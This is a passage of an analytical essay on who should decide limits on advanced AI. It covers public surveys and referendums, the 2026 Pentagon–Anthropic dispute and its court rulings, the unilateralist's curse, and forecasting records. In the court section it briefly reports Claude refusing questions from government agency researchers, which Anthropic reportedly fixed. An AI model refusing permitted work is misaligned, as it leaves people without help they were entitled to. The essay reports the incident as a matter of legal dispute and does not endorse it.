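Surveys come closer to asking Lovely's question. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

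Both sponsors wanted roughly these answers. Gallup's spring 2025 survey of about 3,000 Americans is a useful comparison because its partner was a think tank concerned with keeping America ahead in technology. Gallup asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development.

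Lovely predicts that no country's public would vote to build machines designed to replace its labour. These surveys support him to the extent that few people want an unrestrained race. They are weaker evidence that the public would refuse outright, because the 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was proven safe. Amodei could agree with the second group in principle, but in practice their condition might amount to a ban, since nobody currently knows how to prove that such AI is safe.

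Answers about an unfamiliar subject can also change with the wording. Someone who supports a ban may hesitate if the question mentions cures for cancer or a rival country that plans to keep developing AI. For these reasons, surveys are a guide to what people might decide, and they belong at the advisory end of the scale with the companies' consultations.

### A vote that binds

Voters have occasionally made binding decisions about a technology. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. About 50.5% voted against. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never opened.

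Zwentendorf shows that a public can refuse even at a late stage, but at a higher cost, since Austria had already paid for a whole power station. Lovely suggests putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, to a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Britain's vote to leave the European Union. Such a decision would come at an earlier stage than Austria's in one respect, because recursive self-improvement is still incomplete. But AI systems already help to build their successors, and companies have invested enormous sums on the assumption that progress will continue.

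### Whether a public vote could work

Many people know little about AI, as Anthropic's pilots showed. An assembly can inform its members, and the residents' board that studied genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 reached a careful decision without specialist knowledge. But someone has to choose the briefing material and the witnesses, which can bring back the problem Cremer and Kemp describe. Letting members call their own witnesses and hear from people who disagree would help.

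A harder problem is that an assembly speaks for people who have not heard the briefings its members received. Ireland dealt with this by holding a referendum after its assembly, so that voters could reject what the assembly proposed.

Even well-briefed voters would have no agreed figure for the danger. According to IBTimes Australia, Amodei refuses to give a single probability because he thinks the risk is very low if people make the right choices and could be higher than the usual estimates if they make the wrong ones. Voters would therefore have to decide under deep uncertainty, as the companies already do. How much danger to accept for a given benefit is also partly a question of values, and Dahl thought nobody had special expertise on such questions.

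National votes would also exclude most of the people affected. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a vote in the United States to build superhuman AI would impose the risk on the other 96%. A vote to refuse would not expose foreigners to that danger, though it might delay medicines they need. The objection is therefore stronger against a national vote to build than against a vote to refuse, and stronger still against decisions by a few companies. A worldwide assembly is possible in principle. In 2021, organisers of the Global Assembly on climate change recruited 100 people by lot from around the world, but the assembly had no authority over any government.

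The last objection is that one country's refusal may only move the work elsewhere. Austria's vote did not stop Czechoslovakia from starting to build reactors at Temelín, near the Austrian border, so Austrians gave up the electricity without escaping the danger of an accident. If Amodei is right that others will build powerful AI anyway, one country's refusal would not prevent its dangers either. He particularly fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

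How far this applies depends on which country refuses. A ban in Austria would hardly affect frontier AI, whereas one in the United States would stop most of the leading companies, and moving their staff and data centres abroad would take time. But China could continue. Voters could deal with this by approving a ban that takes effect only if other leading countries accept the same limits. The American and British polls did not offer that choice, so they cannot show how many people would still want their own country to stop if China refused.

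## The case for leaving the limits to elected government, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Referendums on technology are rare, and voters mostly leave questions of national security to the government they elect. Some people would leave the limits on AI to that government too. They argue that a company should not forbid the government any lawful use of a product it buys. Voters can dismiss the government but not the company, however good the company's intentions.

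In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) attributes the strongest version of this argument to Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril. Luckey asks whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. He points out that even a clause against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that can insist on its own reading of the clause helps make those decisions.

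### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for the department's use of Claude had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

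That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In emails over the next three months, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

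Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

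Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. The formal designations followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, had just written the memo justifying them, in which he described Anthropic as hostile. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

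*Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had made its own agreement to supply classified systems within hours of Trump's order. Altman promised to uphold the same safety principles. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in what the news site The Information presented as a memo to his staff. In July OpenAI said its contracts did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

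If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it claims, the Pentagon agreed to roughly the same limits it had found unacceptable from Anthropic. The two companies' terms may still differ in important ways, such as who decides whether a particular use counts as mass surveillance.

### Why two courts reached different results

The Pentagon issued its two designations under different laws, one of which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic contested that law's designation in the appeals court, and challenged the other designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth before Rita Lin, a trial judge in California.

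Section 3252, the law before Judge Lin, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government had claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It backed away from this claim in court, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the department is running it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining argument was that the department did not trust the company, which the official memo attributed mainly to Anthropic's conduct in the press.

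Judge Lin also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. The department had granted the company a top secret clearance while the same two limits were in force, and had recorded no supply chain concern until the argument became public. The punishment came one day after Amodei's statement. The government then kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed using its new Mythos model, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but she objected to its punishing a critic, partly by trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

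The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, so the court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's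 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The laws' different wording explains how Anthropic could be a supply chain risk under one and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against the company, but saw no connection between the speech and the government's action. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, an explanation Judge Lin had considered and rejected.

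Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls the two findings inconsistent. The courts may have differed partly because only Judge Lin had to rule on the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which look much more like punishment than a choice of supplier does. But she also found that the formal designation was retaliation, so the courts did judge much of the same conduct differently.

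The two courts also deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and Steptoe notes that it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin, discussing what appears to be the same incident, found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

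On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court had apparently not ruled by the start of December.

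Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September it planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The appeals court's decision does not bind other agencies. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering its latest Mythos model to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams through a government cloud service.

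### What the military can reasonably demand

People arguing about the dispute tend to merge three separate but compatible claims: that the military must control its tools, that Congress should write the limits on their use, and that a supplier may refuse to sell.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the Pentagon's claim about command on the ground that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A vendor that can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates a risk for an operation even when the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything.

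This is a reasonable worry, since a commander cannot plan to use a tool that may not be available. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations apart from the limits. Still, requiring such a call would give a company a say in the middle of an operation, and a government could sensibly refuse to buy on those terms.

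The argument justifies the Pentagon buying from another company, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems, but not forbidding those contractors to use Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth's announcement did. It also cannot settle which uses of AI should be lawful.

### Why Congress should write the limits

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a law student at Harvard, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the designation an abuse of power. But he thinks the limits were not Anthropic's to set. He calls what the company did "reverse regulation", because a private firm was deciding how public institutions could use an important technology. It was deciding on behalf of almost 350 million Americans, who had no way to hold it accountable.

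He also thinks contracts are a poor way to protect people. A new chief executive or board could quietly drop the limits, and shareholders may resent any that cost money. Anthropic had already weakened its own safety policy, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company almost certainly cannot monitor some classified uses of Claude, and a court would hesitate to stop a president's military operation to enforce a contract.

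Gantt most fears that private limits make public ones less likely. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, he argues, nobody would have protested or called a hearing, and voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

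Events partly support him, because the two limits became a national argument only when the Pentagon tried to remove them. But Anthropic helped cause that argument by refusing in public. If it had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", voters would have had even less to react to.

Amodei's point about outdated surveillance law strengthens Gantt's case. If existing law does not address what AI makes possible, a promise to stay within the law leaves the limits to the officials who interpret it. Luckey wants elected leaders to decide, but Congress would not have considered the question. Anthropic asked for "a statutory process" in June 2026, when the government made it disable its newest models, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

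### Whether refusing is undemocratic

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, has long called for more government oversight of AI. In March 2026 he defended Anthropic's refusal. Wiblin argues that Luckey's appeal to democracy combines two ideas. Democracy requires that the public choose its leaders and that those leaders make decisions about national security, he says, but it does not require private citizens to supply their work for any purpose the government demands, "on pain of destruction". He associates that demand with China and North Korea. He accepts that the Pentagon might reasonably have ended the contract and found a more accommodating supplier.

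The investor Marc Andreessen had mocked people who wanted government control of AI and then opposed it when it came. Wiblin replies that people can support public oversight of AI development without supporting everything a government does to an AI company. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that Anthropic was naive, because no government would tolerate a private company with that much power. Wiblin thinks this may be a good prediction, but that it does not make the government's conduct acceptable. He also doubts that fear of private power explains the Pentagon's actions, since the Pentagon punished one company over a contract and offered looser terms to others building the same technology.

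Wiblin is less convincing when he turns to opinion polls. In a YouGov/*Economist* survey, Americans who thought AI companies should be able to limit what the military does with their products outnumbered those who would give the military a free hand by almost two to one. This shows that Anthropic's position was popular, but not that the company had any authority. If opinion changed, he would presumably still think that Anthropic could refuse to help build autonomous weapons, so his argument has to rest on the right to refuse.

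Gantt and Wiblin disagree less than they appear to. Gantt accepts that Anthropic was within its legal rights, and Wiblin does not claim that a contract is the best place for such limits. They differ mainly on whether Anthropic was refusing to supply something or making policy. A refusal leaves the decision with the government if it can buy a similar product elsewhere. Otherwise, the supplier's terms determine what the government can do.

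The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, so the company's stance was mostly a refusal to supply. OpenAI signed a deal almost at once, and Sanders and Schneier point out that the department had already deployed dozens of models whose parameters are public.

That could change if one company pulled far ahead. Sanders and Schneier wrote in March that the leading models performed about equally well. In April Anthropic announced Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. Officials could have chosen other models, so they presumably thought Mythos offered something extra. A company with powerful AI capabilities that others lack could dictate terms to a government that needed them. Gantt's objection would then be much stronger than it was in February.

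### Whether either side was serving the public

Security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would trust neither side. They call Amodei's stand "primarily posturing". They argue that because rival models are so similar, a reputation for ethics helps to sell one of them. They add that Anthropic knew what kind of customer the Pentagon was when it accepted the contract, and that it had worked with the surveillance company Palantir since 2024.

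They do not blame the Pentagon for wanting weapons without ethical restrictions, since tanks and hand grenades have none, but they object to its threats against a supplier that declined. They think the Pentagon should seek the greatest fighting power the law allows and companies should compete for customers, but members of the public should not assume that either one protects them. They want new legal limits on military uses of AI that people find unacceptable, and stronger legal protection for companies that sell to the government.

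The accusation of posturing is difficult to test. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The potential losses are some evidence against posturing, although the company may have underestimated what a public stand would cost. Sanders and Schneier's remedy does not depend on Amodei's motives, because even if he was sincere, the public has no way to keep his limits in place after he leaves.

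### A government that can punish its critics

Elected government seems a natural forum for holding AI companies to account, but in this dispute the officials imposing the penalty were also Anthropic's customer and the target of its criticism. They also had no settled standard to apply. The department had worked under the two limits for about two years, and neither of the supply chain laws mentions them. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to explain its decision to congressional committees, but Hegseth's letters to them did not describe what less drastic measures it had considered.

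Penalties imposed in this way can discourage the openness that accountability depends on. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the D.C. Circuit gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank later cited the company's warnings about frontier AI when it urged the full court to refuse a rehearing. A company that admits its model is unreliable may therefore give officials evidence to use against it, while a rival with the same problem can keep quiet. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

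The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law increases this danger. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is a black box in this sense, and the other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could probably make a similar case against any of them, which gives officials wide freedom to choose whom to exclude. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that will not send staff into a war zone without enough protection would be a supply chain risk too.

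Courts restrained the government only in part. Judge Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders within a month, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company and was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. A company with less money might have given in before either court ruled.

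This suggests that the officials who negotiate with a company should not also decide, without a clear standard, how severely to punish it for refusing, though it does not make companies better judges of military policy than elected officials. Although Gantt does not make this argument, the kind of law he wants would help by setting the same limits for every supplier. A company would then know in advance what the government could penalise, and a court could more easily tell when the government was actually punishing a company for criticism.

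## Does better knowledge justify acting without consent?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could buy from another company. Some other decisions about advanced AI leave people with no such alternative. If one developer releases a model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, everyone faces the risk, including people who argued against the release. A safety-focused group that thinks it understands such dangers unusually well may feel obliged to act on everyone's behalf. Whether it should do so depends partly on how often well-meaning people in that position are wrong.

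### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason for caution that applies even when no one is selfish or foolish. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful action to happen when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. Each actor estimates the action's net benefit, and some estimates are too high. The most optimistic actor goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

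Suppose any of ten actors could take a harmful action, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. If six of the ten had to agree first, at least six would have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about three in a million, even though each actor's judgment is no better than before.

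Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced in the mid-nineteenth century. Hardly any existed there until 1859, when a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. If ten countries must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing. Buterin's proposed off switch for AI hardware has this weakness. If each of its three signatories had a 5% chance of refusing by mistake on a given occasion, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 14%.

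Both versions of the problem affect frontier AI, because a single developer can release a dangerous model or ruin a joint slowdown by staying out of it.

### What the calculation assumes

The 40% and three-in-a-million figures depend on the actors making their mistakes independently. People in safety-focused groups often read the same essays, attend the same training programmes and move between the same employers, so one bad argument can mislead many of them at once.

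In the extreme case, all ten actors are either right or wrong together. The chance that at least one does the harmful thing then falls from 40% to 5%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from three in a million to 5%. A much weaker correlation still makes the vote far less reliable. If there is only a 2% chance that all ten share the same false belief, the majority will be wrong at least 2% of the time, thousands of times as often as if their errors were independent.

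Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas pointed out in a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that some correlation between voters need not make majority voting worse. But a commenter on a later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, noted that if 90% of a population take their opinion on a topic from one guru, anything the guru favours appears to have overwhelming support, although that support depends on one person's judgement. So a safety-focused group that wants a real check on its thinking needs to consult people who learned about AI from other sources and would lose nothing by disagreeing.

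The calculation also assumes that everyone is pursuing the common good. A company with a model to sell has further reasons to go ahead, which would make the problem worse.

Society can sometimes tolerate individual misjudgments, though, because somebody else will catch them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in badly regulated areas and with new technologies, where society has not yet built those later checks. He wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fell into all three categories.

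### The proposed remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They suggest several ways to do this.

The actors could share their evidence and reasoning, but this takes time, and they may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish how to make a virus spread through the air. And people who have heard the same evidence can still disagree.

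Alternatively, each actor can discount their own estimate by assuming they are the most optimistic of all the people able to take the action. In one version of the model with two actors, each should go ahead only if their estimated benefit is more than about half the size of a typical estimation error. With four actors, it should exceed a full typical error. This method needs no communication, but it requires a reasonable guess about how many others could act, and the paper expresses doubt that people can do such calculations well in practice.

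People can also keep their own opinion and let the group decide, through existing laws, a vote, or an honest guess at how a vote would go. In the model, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work, because a single decider has only one chance to be wrong. In the example with ten actors, such a rule would cut the risk from 40% to 5%.

A rule that puts one safety-focused group in charge only works if everyone else accepts it, and it doesn't protect against that group's own biases. If several groups each put themselves in charge, they recreate the original problem.

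Voting raises the question of who should vote. Polling only those able to act would leave out the millions of people affected. It would also leave out anyone who could have become able to act but decided that it was too dangerous, so a vote among frontier AI developers would exclude everyone who had declined to become one. Deferring to national law would still let the country with the most optimistic government go ahead.

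The most serious objection is that acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history overall. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face enough pressure to conform.

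Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Also, unlike a group that decides for everyone, neither Ellsberg nor Tubman took a choice away from the people most affected. Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to make its own decisions, and Tubman helped people who wanted to leave. Their cases are better precedents for an employee who exposes danger at an AI company than for a company that imposes a risk on the world. The 2013 paper also warned that conformity could help already powerful groups stick together, and an AI company could misuse the principle this way to keep such an employee quiet.

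### Disagreements about values

Sharing evidence can settle a disagreement about how a model will behave, but not one about how much risk people should accept for its benefits. Someone who is right about how the model will behave still faces Estlund's challenge to explain what gives them authority over others.

Surveys often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Experts were also far more likely to expect AI to make people better at solving problems, so part of the gap is about facts. But about two-thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Two people who agree on all of these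 predictions could still disagree about whether AI's overall effect would be positive, because one of them cares more about relationships.

### When there is no time to ask

People who want to act without consent usually argue that asking would take too long. That argument is convincing only if waiting would make it too late to act. If intruders are copying a dangerous model tonight, its developer has to cut off their access before consulting anyone. But a developer that expects a competitor to release a similar model next year has time to consult many people.

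It also matters whether the action can be reversed. A company that suspends a worrying model can restore it once others have examined the evidence. If it publishes the model's parameters instead, people can keep copies that nobody can recall. Acting before getting consent is therefore easier to defend when the chance to act will soon be gone and others can reverse the action later than when the action is permanent and waiting would do little harm.

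The hardest cases are those in which the chance to act is about to disappear and the action cannot be undone. Supporters of a pivotal act believe they would face this situation. Urgency cannot settle such a case, because a mistaken action would be as final as a missed chance, and the claim that time is short is itself an estimate that might be wrong.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had to make such an estimate in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided at first to tell nobody, but after the war began he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the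 likelihood that the United States would use the weapon offensively. His fear was reasonable given what he knew at the time, but he could not undo what he had started. People who join the AI race because they believe somebody worse will otherwise win it are making a similar judgement about their rivals.

Waiting can also do harm. A pause in AI research might delay a medicine, and patients could die before it arrived. So a group that delays a technology for everyone also needs to justify its decision.

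### How the forecasts have fared

Safety-focused groups can claim some credit for taking rapid AI progress seriously when many others did not. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats and others superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

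Experts made a similar error in a later Forecasting Research Institute survey. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecast was still too low.

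The errors continued in the same direction in 2026. In the spring, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

These results count in favour of people who expected fast progress, but safety-focused forecasters also made mistakes. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published an influential forecast whose central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her premises held up well but that her date was about twenty years too late. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become superintelligent within about three years, overestimated the speed of progress.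 In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, and later raised this to about 75%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. If he is right, some of the best forecasts came from people with large financial interests in the technology, so accurate forecasting is a poor reason to let someone decide alone.

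Expertise may also give only a small advantage. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple formula that assumed existing trends would continue. A member of the public could have matched them with the same method, though not on every question.

A group that wants to intervene also needs to predict what its own actions will change, which may take a different skill from ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, what follows?", they did significantly worse. Human forecasters might have the same difficulty.

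### Whether safety advocates sped up the race

Some people who warned about powerful AI also helped start the companies now racing to build it. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that they brought about the outcome they feared by persuading ambitious people that such AI was possible and enormously important.

He begins with DeepMind, now part of Google. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, was a major donor to AI safety work. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, committed $30 million to OpenAI and received a board seat. Anthropic's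 founders left OpenAI citing safety arguments, and their company soon received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors. From 2015 the movement also invited the companies to recruit at its conferences.

Landau-Taylor says this was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading members of the rationalist community whether raising awareness of the danger might inspire people to build AI faster. As he remembers it, both knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one side's recollection of private conversations, but the worry clearly existed at the time.

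The links between safety advocates and the companies are strong evidence that the advocates helped the companies start, but weaker evidence about how much sooner frontier AI arrived as a result. Google was already investing in neural networks, the technology behind today's models, and a striking academic result in 2012 had drawn other large companies into the field. DeepMind and OpenAI might have found other backers, or rivals might have taken their place a few years later. It is reasonable to say that safety advocates accelerated frontier AI, but an overstatement to say they caused it. Whether the acceleration did net harm is an open question, the same one raised by Anthropic's argument for joining the race.

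A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, accepts that the movement achieved "the exact opposite" of its goals by sparking an arms race, but disagrees with Landau-Taylor about what to do now. Landau-Taylor thinks delay is pointless, or even harmful, because American institutions are becoming less competent and might handle the technology worse in ten years. The reply predicts that dangerous AI will cause some smaller disasters first, and that slower development would give people time to learn from them. Many safety researchers also want time for technical work, which can accumulate even while governments get worse. Landau-Taylor largely overlooks this reason for delay, which holds only if researchers make enough progress in the extra time.

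He also saw no good reason to think that superintelligent AI was near. Most forecasts since then have underestimated the pace of AI progress, which makes his confidence harder to share, but good test results do not establish that superintelligence is close. His account of the companies' origins does not depend on whether it is.

Landau-Taylor also predicted that if safety advocates convinced the American government of AI's importance, the government would develop the technology for military purposes instead of stopping it. The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" of Claude partly fits this prediction, although the Pentagon was buying models from private companies and had not taken over their research.

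This history suggests a limit to what safety-focused groups know. Some of their members recognised the importance of AI years before most people did, and at least a few saw that talking about it might start a race. They were much less successful at choosing actions that would prevent one.

### What the records cannot show about the danger

A forecaster who is right about the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about its dangers. They might correctly predict that AI systems will soon write most software, for example, but misjudge whether people will lose control of those systems. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no connection between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how worried they were about existential risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little help in deciding whose estimate of the danger to believe.

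The history of the companies doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is either, because people can make a real danger worse by warning about it badly and can also waste years on an imaginary one. If safety advocates did accelerate the AI race, though, that is a reason to question their next plan.

At the time of the institute's report, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The next group will be settled in 2030, three years after the earliest date Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive.

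## How a safety mandate could turn into unaccountable power

A safety-focused group can judge the danger of AI correctly and still end up with power that nobody can check. In the past, anyone who wanted that much power needed many people to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing German official, declared himself chancellor after mutinous troops took Berlin. He fled within a week, after civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city.

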